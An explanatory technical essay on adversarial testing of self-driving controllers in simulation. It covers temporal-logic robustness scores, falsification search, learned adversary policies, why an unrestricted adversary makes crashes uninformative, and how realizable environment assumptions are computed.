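# Adversarial testing of autonomous systems: why an unrestricted environment makes it trivial, and which assumptions make failures informative

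## How a driving system is tested against a simulated adversary

Engineers use adversarial testing to look for faults in autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and other robots. They run the control software in a simulation of its surroundings, and a search program controls those surroundings to make the software fail. Each failure is supposed to point to something worth repairing, but whether it does depends heavily on what the search program is allowed to make the other cars and the pedestrians do. Researchers have proposed several quite different ways to limit this.

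Engineers use simulation because road testing is slow and dangerous. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of more than 11 billion miles of driving to establish with 95% confidence that a system is 20% safer than the average human driver. Some encounters are also too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a pedestrian stepping out close in front of the car, but engineers can repeat them in a simulator as often as they like. By 2021 the robotaxi company Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles.

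A simple test has two cars in one lane of a highway. The car behind is the ego, meaning the vehicle under test together with its control software. The car in front is the adversary, the part of the simulated environment that the search program steers. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, built this test in the CARLA driving simulator, a program that moves both cars forward in small steps of time and feeds the ego's software what it needs to react. Their ego uses an adaptive cruise controller, which adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. At every step the controller computes a command

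u = K_p (d − d_safe) + K_d (v_lead − v_ego)

where d is the distance to the lead car, d_safe is the smallest distance the engineers accept, the two v's are the speeds, and K_p and K_d are fixed numbers that engineers tune. A positive u calls for more speed and a negative u for less, within the limits of what the controller may command. So the ego speeds up when it has room to spare and slows down when it is closing in.

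### Turning a requirement into a number

The test also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the ego must do. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a computer to check. Researchers mostly write such requirements in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. In STL the requirement on the cruise controller is

G[0,T](d ≥ d_safe)

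The G stands for "globally", and the brackets hold the time window, here from the start of the test to its end at T seconds. A run satisfies the formula if the distance d never falls below d_safe during that window. Qin and colleagues set d_safe at 4.7 metres and measured d from front bumper to front bumper. Their simulated car is 4.54 metres long, so the smallest gap allowed between the cars is 16 centimetres. This is too short to be a sensible following distance, so the specification amounts to "do not hit the car in front".

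A true-or-false verdict is not much help to a search program, since a run in which the ego stopped just short and a run in which it never came near the lead car both count as a pass. STL therefore has a second reading, which assigns each run a robustness value: positive if the run satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and larger in size the wider the margin. For the car-following formula the rule is short. Take d − d_safe at every moment and keep the smallest result. Here are two runs with made-up distances:

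| Time (s) | Run A: d (m) | Run A: d − 4.7 | Run B: d (m) | Run B: d − 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 2.5 |

Run A has a robustness value of 0.5, so the ego met its specification by a margin of half a metre. Run B has a robustness value of −0.1, so the ego broke its specification, even though the bumpers stayed at least 6 centimetres apart. The value depends only on the worst moment of a run, so larger distances before and after that moment do not improve it.

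Longer formulas follow the same pattern. "Not" flips the sign of the value, "and" keeps the smaller of two values, and "eventually", written F, keeps the largest value in the window, whereas G keeps the smallest. When a formula joins quantities in different units, the score depends on the choice of units. Suppose the ego must keep its distance and stay under the speed limit, and in one run it has 0.5 metres and 8 km/h to spare. The robustness value is 0.5. If the distance is measured in centimetres instead, the margins become 50 and 8, so the speed margin now decides the score, although the driving hasn't changed. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list this sensitivity to scale among the known difficulties of using robustness to guide a search. Testers can rescale the quantities first if they know the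 range of each one.

Driving researchers still routinely use robustness values. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, scores runs with them, and *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses them to steer simulated traffic towards dangerous situations.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the automated search for a counterexample, a recorded run in which the ego violates its specification. On the car-following test it goes like this:

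1. The search program chooses the adversary's behaviour as a short list of numbers, say the lead car's acceleration at seven moments, with the simulator filling in the values between them.
2. The simulator plays the encounter from start to end. The lead car does what the list prescribes, and the ego's own software drives the ego.
3. A monitor computes the robustness value of the run.
4. If the value is negative, the program has a counterexample and stops. If not, it picks new numbers in the light of the scores so far and goes back to the simulator, until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

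Let x be the list of numbers, f(x) the run that the simulator produces from it, and ρ(f(x)) the robustness value of that run. The program searches for the x that minimises ρ(f(x)), but any x with ρ(f(x)) < 0 is enough. It doesn't need to analyse the ego's software, which is a large part of the method's appeal because driving software often contains neural networks too big to analyse directly.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example with real simulator output. It tests a model of a car with an automatic transmission against the specification that the car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Each input consists of ten numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaked at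 119.6 within the window, a robustness value of +0.42. With full throttle at all seven points, it reached 120.2, a value of −0.21, so that run is a counterexample. A search program can use the robustness value to measure how close the first run came to a violation, which a result of "pass" alone would not show.

Programs choose their next inputs in different ways. The robustness function has kinks and many local low points because it is built from minimums and maximums, so a search that only moves downhill tends to get stuck. Simulated annealing, one of the older remedies, takes a random step from the current input. It always keeps the new input if the score falls and sometimes keeps it if the score rises, which lets the search escape a local low point. Other tools generate new inputs from the best earlier ones, or build a faster approximation of the system and search that.

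The choice of method matters because each input tried requires a simulation. On the speed specification, purely random inputs found no counterexample in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. FReaK, the best tool on that specification in a 2025 competition, needed 4.8 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs and told it which numbers were throttle and which were brake. The model succeeded on the first simulation every time, which is less surprising given that holding down the accelerator violates the specification. It came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 specifications and found no counterexample on four others, though it had only 100 simulations per attempt.

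### Fixed moves and reactive policies

The procedure above produces a fixed sequence of moves, so the lead car brakes at second three wherever the ego car is. Qin and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a small pursuit game on a square grid.

The ego and the adversary each occupy a cell. At every step the ego moves away from the adversary, and if a wall is in the way it stays where it is. The adversary captures the ego by coming close enough, where closeness is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. The ego's specification is to avoid capture for k steps:

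G[0,k](distance > r)

The adversary can move at most one cell per step in either direction. Without this speed limit, it could jump onto the ego's cell and win immediately.

A falsification tool can find that, from one starting position, the adversary traps the ego in the top left corner by moving up three times and left twice. The same five moves don't produce a capture if the ego starts in the top left corner and the adversary in the bottom right. They will almost certainly also fail if the ego can move two cells per step. The moves fail because they are specific to one start and one version of the ego, not because the ego has become better at escaping in a way that matters to its designers.

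The alternative is to search for a policy, a rule that maps each situation to a move. In the pursuit game, a policy takes the positions of both players and returns the adversary's next step, so the adversary can head for the ego wherever the ego is. Researchers usually obtain such policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many rounds, receives a reward based on how they turn out, and shifts towards the moves that led to higher rewards. The adversary's reward is high when the ego's robustness value is low. Control engineers call the fixed sequence "open-loop" and the policy "closed-loop", because only the policy uses what the ego does to choose the adversary's next move.

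Qin and colleagues trained a policy on a four-by-four grid against an ego that moved two cells per step. It captured the ego from 163 of the 240 possible starting positions, about 68%, compared with about 10% for policies that moved at random. Without further training, the same policy captured the ego from 422 of 600 starts on a five-by-five grid and from 174 of 240 against an ego that moved four cells per step. On a ten-by-ten grid, it succeeded from only 917 of 9,900 starts, about 9%, compared with 33 for the random policy. The random policy is also a weak baseline because it doesn't chase the ego. Still, the results show that a trained policy can transfer to starts and egos for which a recorded sequence would be useless.

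*Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, describes the quick tests that programmers run before merging a change into the main version of the software. A full falsification run takes too long at that point, and replaying recorded sequences may miss the fault if the ego vehicle now behaves a little differently. An adversary that is already trained can play against the new version immediately, which is useful to a company that changes its driving software every day.

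Fixed sequences still have some advantages over policies. The search program needs only a final score from the simulator, whereas a policy needs access to the state of the game during play. Reinforcement learning can also take a great many simulations, and training is sometimes unstable. But fixed sequences are brittle, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with length. With four moves to choose from, there are 1,024 sequences of five moves and about a trillion of twenty. Corso and colleagues suggest that policies may be easier to find for long tests, because a policy does not spell out the whole sequence.

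### What engineers want from a counterexample

Either kind of search produces a recording, which is supposed to be evidence of a fault that engineers can repair. They can replay it, find the moment when the robustness value was lowest, and trace the controller's actions backwards from there.

Suppose the recording shows the ego 15 metres behind the lead car and closing at 8 metres per second, and K_p and K_d are both 1. The controller computes u = (15 − 4.7) − 8 = 2.3. The command is positive, so the ego is still speeding up, even though at its present closing speed it will break its specification in about 1.3 seconds. An engineer can address this fault by doubling K_d, which gives 10.3 − 16 = −5.7 and makes the ego slow down. The engineer then replays the encounter with the new setting and runs the search again in case the change has introduced another failure.

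Corso and colleagues describe the purpose of falsification as discovering previously unknown failure modes. A search that finds no failures adds some confidence with each simulation, but it does not prove that the ego vehicle is safe. That would take a mathematical proof covering everything the environment could do, which is possible for small systems but quickly becomes unmanageable for large ones. Much of the method's value in practice therefore comes from the counterexamples it finds, and a counterexample is worth investigating only if the ego vehicle could have done something better.

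Nothing in the search procedure guarantees that. The program lowers the score using any behaviour it is allowed, so the result depends on which behaviours are allowed. The usual definitions of falsification do mention such a limit. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ask for an "admissible" input, and Ernst et al. (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021*, a report on the yearly competition between falsification tools, require inputs "subject to given constraints". In the transmission example the constraints are easy to state, because the pedal's travel limits the throttle setting to between 0 and 100. Another driver's behaviour has no such fixed range, so somebody has to decide whether the lead car may brake as hard as it can for no reason, stop dead in a moving lane, or reverse down the highway towards the ego.

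## Why an unrestricted adversary always wins

The usual example of an adversary with too much freedom is a lead car that reverses down the highway. Qin and colleagues (2023) use it to explain why they restrict the adversary. They argue that if the lead car may drive backwards, nobody can design a cruise controller that keeps a safe distance, and finding violations is trivial. In *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car that drives the wrong way down the freeway and tries to hit everything. They write that testers typically have no interest in such a car.

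Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The adversary can force a violation against every controller.
2. A test that every controller fails cannot tell a good controller from a bad one.
3. So a failure in that test is no evidence of a bug in the controller under test.

The conclusion is fairly modest. The controller may be full of bugs, but this particular crash gives no reason to think so.

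### The reversing car in numbers

Suppose the ego is standing still 10 metres from the lead car, and the lead car starts to reverse with an acceleration of 2 m/s². After t seconds it has covered ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres, so it reaches the ego when t² = 10, after about 3.2 seconds. No choice of K_p and K_d prevents this, and neither does switching to another company's cruise controller. If the controller can only speed up and brake, the best it can do is keep the ego still, since moving forward brings the crash sooner.

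A real car has a reverse gear, though. Let the ego use it, with the same acceleration as the lead car and the same top speed of 10 m/s, but with a reaction delay of one second. Both cars then go through the same speeds, the ego always one second later. The gap stops shrinking once both have reached top speed, and by then the ego has lost

top speed × delay = 10 m/s × 1 s = 10 m

which is the whole gap. The cars touch after six seconds. If the delay is only half a second, the ego loses 5 metres and gets away. So against this adversary premise 1 is false for an ego that can reverse. Some controllers escape and others don't, and a crash would be a good reason to look for slow software.

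Small changes make the premise true again. If the lead car's top speed is slightly higher than the ego's, it eventually closes any gap. If another car is standing behind the ego, or the test forbids reversing, the ego can't escape by reversing. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the ego has no such escape anyway, because the cruise controller sets only the throttle and both cars drive in a single lane. The claim that no safe controller exists always depends on which moves the controller and the adversary can make.

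A crash close to this example happened in Las Vegas in November 2017, when a truck backing into an alley struck a self-driving shuttle. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*, the US accident investigators' brief on the crash, lists no injuries. The shuttle had detected the truck and slowed down, according to KNPR's *Feds* (2019), a local radio report. The investigators thought the truck driver was probably at fault, but they also listed as a contributing factor that the attendant on board had no quick access to a controller that could have sounded the horn or moved the shuttle. As in the example, the ego's chance of escape depended on which moves it had.

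### An adversary that can teleport

The reversing car at least obeys the laws of motion. A simulated car doesn't have to, because a program can overwrite its position. To set up a run, Qin and colleagues let both cars accelerate to the chosen speed, then teleport them to the chosen distance from each other before starting the test. An adversary that could use the same command during the test could force a collision by putting itself directly in front of the ego's bumper.

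Without the limit of one cell per step in the grid pursuit game, an adversary that moves second lands on the ego's cell however far the ego moves. The distance is then 0, and because the specification requires a distance greater than r, the robustness value is 0 − r = −r. This is the lowest possible score, and every ego gets it, so it can't be used to rank them.

With the speed limit in place, the outcome depends on where the players start and how the ego moves, and even the trained adversary often fails. On the highway Qin and colleagues add a similar restriction:

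G(v_min ≤ v_lead ≤ v_limit)

The lead car must stay below the speed limit and above a minimum speed of 0.1. Any minimum above zero prevents it from reversing. Under this rule, the paper's two learning algorithms produced adversaries with success rates of about 55%. The cruise controller still collides often, but the adversary no longer wins by default.

### What engineers can learn from a crash that nobody avoids

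Premise 2 is a point about evidence, and medical statistics has a standard way to put it. The likelihood ratio of a positive test result is the probability of that result in people with the disease, divided by its probability in people without it. For a crash test the corresponding ratio is

LR = P(crash | faulty controller) / P(crash | sound controller)

It tells engineers how far a crash should move their opinion, through a form of Bayes' theorem:

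odds of a fault after the crash = odds before the crash × LR

Suppose the testers think there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that this week's software has a braking fault. When the lead car reverses, faulty and sound controllers both crash with probability 1. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, so a crash leaves the chance of a fault at 20%. In a gentler test, the lead car brakes hard but never reverses. Suppose 60% of faulty versions and 5% of sound ones crash in it (the numbers are invented). The ratio is now 12, so a crash raises the odds to 12 to 4, and the chance of a fault to 75%.

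*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) calls a test with a ratio of 1 useless. The reversing car is such a test, though this is easy to miss because its sensitivity, the share of faulty controllers it detects, is 100%. Its specificity, the share of sound controllers that pass, is zero. Youden's index, a common summary of a test's quality, adds the two and subtracts 1, which gives 0, the same score as a coin flip.

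The argument also holds if premise 1 is only nearly true. Suppose one sound controller in a hundred escapes the reversing car while every faulty one crashes. The ratio becomes 1/0.99, about 1.01, and the 20% becomes 20.2%. The test is nearly useless because sound controllers crash about as often as faulty ones.

Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem when they used adversaries to train software. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that builds mazes to give a learning agent practice on hard cases. If the builder is rewarded only for making the agent score badly, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze with no way through. The paper's remedy is to send a second agent through the same maze and reward the builder with the second agent's score minus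 the first's. This builds premise 2 into the reward. In a maze that nobody can solve, both agents do equally badly and the builder's reward is zero, so it has to find mazes that the second agent solves and the first doesn't.

Treating an unavoidable crash as a bug can also make the ego worse. Suppose the test lasts 20 seconds, the ego cannot reverse, and the lead car backs towards it. The lead car covers 25 metres while accelerating to 10 m/s and another 150 metres in the remaining 15 seconds, so a stationary ego passes if it starts more than 175 metres back. Engineers could make the ego pass by having it always stay that far behind, though it could still fail a longer test. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, warn against such overly defensive driving, which confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

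### Two meanings of "trivial"

Qin and colleagues call the violations trivial in the sense that they take no effort to find. The premises concern a separate point, that such a violation is uninformative once found. The two are easy to confuse because the reversing car example both takes no effort to find and is uninformative.

A failure that is easy to find can be very informative. If a programmer sets K_d to zero by mistake, the cruise controller ignores how fast the ego is closing in, and an adversary that brakes at random will probably cause a crash within a few runs. The bug is serious, and engineers benefit from finding it quickly.

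A failure can also be hard to find but uninformative. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van 3 metres ahead of a moving car. A search program might need thousands of simulation runs to find this failure, because it has to get the moment right to a fraction of a second. But at 10 m/s, a driver with a one-second reaction time travels 10 metres before the brakes come on, so this counterexample is no more informative than the one with the reversing car.

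Each meaning therefore needs its own measurement. To measure how easy failures are to find, Qin and colleagues count how often an adversary that moves at random wins. On a two-by-two grid it caught the ego from 4 of 12 starting positions, so success there is not much of an achievement, but on a ten-by-ten grid it almost never succeeded. This count cannot show whether a capture was informative. Finding that out requires putting a different ego in the same situation and seeing whether it does better.

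Much of the field still mostly counts collisions. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that most generators of dangerous scenarios treat collision as the goal, although a collision count combines the ego's failures with encounters that no reasonable driver could have survived. *KG-ASG* (2026), which presents a scenario generator, uses the term "false attack success" for collisions that an unconstrained program causes by violating lane rules, accelerating abnormally or driving off the road.

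*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault separately from those that were not, and treats the second kind as uninformative. For an ego that drives at constant velocity, the paper's adversarial scenes raised at-fault collisions from 8.00% to 17.25%, while the others fell from 10.35% to 6.34%. Separating the two is better than reporting a single count, but fault is only a rough guide to whether a collision is informative. A driver who is not at fault may still have had time to brake, and a controller that never uses that time has a weakness engineers would want to know about.

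### Could the ego leave the lane?

If the next lane is free and the ego can steer, it may well avoid the reversing car by steering around it. However, an ego that starts from a standstill has about three seconds and must drive towards the reversing car to get out of its lane. Where steering works, a crash would separate controllers that swerve in time from those that don't.

The reply works against the example, but the argument still holds because an unrestricted adversary can steer too. Qin and colleagues also test a two-lane highway, where the adversary starts in the left lane and merges to the right. They require it to be ahead of the ego when it merges, and note that without this rule it can always cause a sideways crash. A test may also contain several adversaries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw a car in heavy traffic with other cars on every side, and observe that it can do nothing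 to guarantee that the others won't hit it. They call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time, and conclude that absolute safety is impossible. The drawing shows ordinary cars on an ordinary road, so premise 1 doesn't depend on strange physics. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the safety rules that grew out of this work, says that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

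Giving the ego more moves helps only while the adversary's moves stay limited. Testers have to check premise 1 again whenever they change what the ego or the adversary can do, since a crash may be informative about a car that can steer and reverse even if it was uninformative about a cruise controller.

### Later and gentler crashes

Another reply is that controllers can differ even when all of them crash. This is true of the reversing car. Here is the example again, still with a 10-metre gap and a lead car that reverses at 2 m/s²:

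| What the ego does | Time until contact | Closing speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rolling forward at 5 m/s | 1.5 s | 8.1 m/s |
| Stands still | 3.2 s | 6.3 m/s |
| Reverses after a delay of 1 s | 6.0 s | about 0 |

The ego vehicle that keeps rolling has a fault, so it takes less than half as long to crash as the one that stands still, and it crashes with about 60% more energy. A test that records only whether a crash occurred misses this difference.

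Engineers can use a score that measures how bad a crash was. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses a requirement whose robustness value is strongly negative for a high-speed collision and close to zero for a glancing one. The car-following formula doesn't measure severity, because its value is the smallest distance minus 4.7 metres. For two solid cars in line, the measured distance cannot fall below one car length, 4.54 metres, so a gentle touch and a violent crash both score about −0.16.

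With a score for severity, premise 2 no longer applies in its simple form, and the objection succeeds because the engineers have in effect changed the specification to something like "never get hit at more than 7 m/s", which some controllers can meet against this adversary and others can't. The objection also relies on the example's assumption that the lead car's acceleration is limited to 2 m/s². Without any limit, the adversary can hit every ego at any speed, so the score can't distinguish between controllers. In addition to considering severity, the 2018 work says that testers should distinguish avoidable collisions from those that a pedestrian or another car made unavoidable.

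### When the specification is wrong

A failure that no controller can avoid can still be useful if the specification is at fault. Suppose a tester starts the ego vehicle 4.5 metres behind the lead car, measured between front bumpers, but requires a distance of at least 4.7 metres. Every controller fails at time zero, and the tester should correct the test rather than the controller.

Mistakes like this are common. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) collected formal requirements in a user study and found errors often enough that they built a tool for debugging requirements.

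Researchers who generate controllers automatically from specifications use unbeatable environments to find missing assumptions. They call a specification unrealizable if no controller can meet it, often because, as *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes, it assumes too little about the environment. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) start from a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation however the system responds. In one example, a system that answers requests must keep sending valid grants forever, but it may not mark anything as valid while the environment's "clear" signal is on. The environment can win by leaving "clear" on permanently. Their algorithm uses the counter-strategy to generate assumptions that would rule it out. The first assumption generated, that requests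 must repeatedly pause, does not help because the environment can still leave "clear" on, so the algorithm must then handle a new counter-strategy.

People can also learn directly from these strategies. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a case study with a small robot in which adding a feature often produced a specification that no controller could meet. In the harder cases, the engineers had a tool compute an environment that beats every controller, then played against it by hand, making the moves they had intended for the robot. Losing often showed them what they had forgotten to write down, but when the game ran through long chains of nearly identical steps, the cause remained very hard to find.

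This objection is correct, so the argument supports only a narrow conclusion. A failure that every controller would suffer is not evidence of a bug in the controller, but it may well be evidence of a mistake in the specification or in the environment's rules. An engineer can't tell from the recording of a single crash which of the three is at fault, so before changing the software, the engineer needs to find out whether any controller could have passed.

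## What an assumption about the environment has to achieve

Before running any tests, engineers can write down what the environment may do and check whether some controller could cope with all of it. If one could, every failure in the test counts against the ego. Researchers who generate controllers automatically have studied this question, called realizability, since the 1960s.

### Realizability as a game

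*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes realizability as a game between a system and its environment. In a driving test, the system is the ego, which chooses its steering and speed, and the environment chooses what everyone else does. The two take turns, and the ego loses if the run violates the specification. A strategy is a rule that chooses a player's next move based on everything that has happened so far, so a controller is a strategy for the ego. The specification is realizable if the ego has a winning strategy, which is one that meets the specification whatever the environment does.

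An environment assumption cuts down what the environment may do. Testers need it to cut enough for this to hold:

some controller C meets the specification against every admissible behaviour

If C exists, a crash in an admissible run is a fault of the ego. C would have met the specification against the same adversary, so the crash was avoidable. C also meets the specification against every other admissible adversary, so engineers can remove this failure without having to accept a new one elsewhere.

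The argument only works if C has the same brakes, sensors and reaction time as the ego. If C knows in advance what a pedestrian will do, engineers learn nothing from its success about a car that can only react to what it observes. C should also be something people would want to ride in. When the lead car can only move forwards, a parked ego never hits it and so meets the specification "do not hit the car in front". Testers can rule this out by also requiring the ego to make progress.

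*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, relies on a theorem that one of the two players always has a winning strategy in games of this kind. So if no controller can win against every environment, the environment has a single counter-strategy that defeats every controller. The reversing lead car is such a counter-strategy against cruise controllers that cannot reverse.

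### Crashes that are avoidable only in hindsight

A fallen branch lies across the middle of a road, with a gap on each side wide enough for a car. A pedestrian stands behind it. The ego is 10 metres away and driving at 15 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres to stop, so it has to steer for one of the gaps now. Before the ego gets there, the pedestrian steps into one of the gaps.

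| | Pedestrian steps left | Pedestrian steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Ego steers left | crash | no crash |
| Ego steers right | no crash | crash |

Whichever way the pedestrian went, an investigator with the recording can name a manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash. But a pedestrian who waits for the ego to commit itself and then steps the same way hits every controller. The difference is in the order of two words:

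- Realizable: *some* controller is safe against *every* behaviour.
- Avoidable in hindsight: for *every* behaviour, *some* controller is safe.

Avoidability in hindsight is a weaker condition than realizability, and testers who mistake the first for the second can keep changing the software without improving it. For example, the ego vehicle steers left and crashes, so the engineers change the software to steer right. The next search finds a pedestrian who steps right, and the engineers change it back.

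Kress-Gazit and Torfah discuss the same gap when they ask how a tool could explain to its user that a specification is unrealizable. The simplest explanation would be a countertrace, a fixed sequence of environment moves that no response can survive, but some unrealizable specifications have none. In the branch example, neither "left" nor "right" is a countertrace, though every controller that always steers the same way fails on one of them. For some specifications, no finite set of sequences is enough. So every crash in a recorded library may be avoidable, even though no controller can beat the adversary that produced them.

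The ego is at fault for driving at 15 m/s so close to a blocked road only if it had a choice. If the test starts 50 metres from the branch, a controller that brakes promptly can stop in time, so a crash is the ego's fault. Realizability therefore depends on where the run starts, and if the search program picks the starting positions, the assumption has to cover those too.

### Computing a weak assumption

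An assumption about the environment should be strong enough to make the specification realizable and otherwise as weak as possible. Testers can easily make a specification realizable by forbidding many behaviours, but any behaviour they exclude might have exposed a fault. If they assume that the lead car never brakes, for example, a cruise controller faces little danger, and even one that ignores its closing speed may pass.

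Chatterjee and colleagues compute such assumptions from a graph of the game, in which the dots are positions and the arrows are moves. Their method has two steps:

1. Find the positions from which the players could still meet the specification if they cooperated. Delete every environment arrow that leads from one of these to a position beyond saving.
2. Add fairness conditions to some of the remaining environment arrows. A fairness condition requires that if the environment has the chance to make a certain move infinitely often, it makes that move infinitely often.

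A queue of two cars illustrates the deletion step. The gap between them is 1, 2 or 3 car lengths (larger gaps count as 3), and a gap of 0 is a crash. In each round, the ego, which is the rear car, stays put or rolls forward one length. The lead car then moves forward one length, stays put or reverses one length. Without restrictions, the lead car can always cause a crash by reversing every round.

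If the cars cooperated, they could simply both stand still, so every position with a gap of at least 1 can still be saved. The table gives the gap after each move of the lead car:

| Gap before the lead car moves | Forward | Stay | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | **0** |

Only one arrow leads to a crash, so the method deletes "reverse" at a gap of 1. The lead car may still reverse when the gap is larger. The ego then wins as long as it doesn't roll forward at a gap of 1. If it does, the ego is responsible for the crash.

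For a pure safety requirement like "never crash", this step is enough. The fairness step matters when the ego must also make progress, for example by rolling forward infinitely often. The lead car can then make the ego fail by standing still forever at a gap of 1. A fairness condition prevents this by requiring the lead car to pull forward infinitely often if the gap is 1 infinitely often. The ego can then meet both requirements by waiting when the gap is 1 and rolling forward when it is larger.

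Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that nobody can ever observe a violation of a condition that something will happen "sooner or later", because the event may still be about to happen. A simulated run ends after T seconds, so in practice testers would have to give the lead car a deadline.

The deletion step takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Chatterjee and colleagues instead start with fairness conditions on all environment arrows and drop them one at a time, as long as the ego still wins, until no more can be dropped.

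Building the graph is a bigger obstacle. Building it from a formula in temporal logic can take time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula, which is already about 4 billion at n = 5. A driving simulator also has no finite graph, because positions and speeds vary continuously. Testers would first have to divide them into cells, as the example does with car lengths.

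Researchers can also restrict the environment without banning any particular move. In *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications*, Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2019) consider a program that shares a resource between two clients. The program must eventually serve both, but it may not take the resource from a client that is still going to release it, and it can't tell a slow client from one that will never release it. An ego vehicle stuck behind a stopped van has much the same problem. Dimitrova and colleagues assume that the clients' signals settle into a repeating pattern, and that the lead-in plus one repetition takes k steps. Under this assumption, a client that hasn't released the resource after k steps never will, so the program can give it to the other client.

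They also study a looser goal, a controller that meets the specification on at least a share 1 − ε of the possible input sequences. That may be enough for building a controller, but a tester could no longer conclude from a failure that the controller is at fault, because the remaining sequences may include some on which every controller fails.

### Why there may be no single weakest assumption

The branch example has two competing assumptions. The ego can safely steer right if testers assume that the pedestrian steps left, and it can safely steer left if they assume that the pedestrian steps right. Assuming only that the pedestrian steps left or right isn't enough, because the ego can't predict which it will be. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with the same structure, built from two input signals, and conclude that a unique weakest assumption need not exist.

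The choice between assumptions can also be a choice between driving styles. Let the two cars now creep along in traffic, with the ego starting one length behind. In each round the ego widens the gap by one length, keeps it or closes it by one. Then the lead car moves, and reversing now costs two lengths:

| Gap before the lead car moves | Speeds up | Keeps speed | Brakes | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
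| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The deletion step removes all three moves that end in a crash, which is more than necessary. A careful ego widens the gap in every round, so the gap is always at least 2 when the lead car moves, and banning "reverse" at a gap of 2 is enough. A tailgating ego always returns to a gap of 1, so the lead car must instead be banned from braking or reversing at that gap. Each ban makes the specification realizable, and neither is weaker than the other.

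The deletion step imposes both restrictions because it looks for an assumption that works from every position where failure can still be avoided, including those the ego reached by driving badly. This is a serious drawback because the adversary may never brake in front of a tailgater, so testing will never reveal that tailgating is dangerous. An engineer would surely choose only the ban on reversing, but that choice depends on a view about how people ought to drive, which the graph doesn't contain.

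Chatterjee and colleagues claim that the smallest set of deletions is unique for any given starting position, provided that every deleted move leads directly to a violation. Brenguier (2018), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, refutes this with a game in which the system sends one of two signals and the environment must send back the same one. Forbidding the wrong reply to just one of the signals is enough, because the system can then always send that signal. Either signal will do, so the smallest set is not unique.

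There can even be infinitely many weakest assumptions. Brenguier proves this with a system that may wait any length of time before it commits. A driving example is an ego that must eventually pull out at a junction with a blocked view. It can pull out safely in second 1 if no car arrives then, in second 2 if no car arrives then, and so on. None of these assumptions about traffic implies another.

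### Assumptions that the ego can break

Engineers usually combine an assumption and a requirement into one formula:

assumption → guarantee

In logic, an implication is true whenever its assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the danger with a football coach who promises to win the match if none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by winning, or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

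Automatic tools find such loopholes. In one of the paper's examples, a system must answer every request in the next step. The assumption is that the environment never stops sending requests but doesn't repeat one before it has been answered. A system that never answers satisfies the formula, because after the first request the environment must either repeat the request too early or stop sending requests for good, and both break the assumption.

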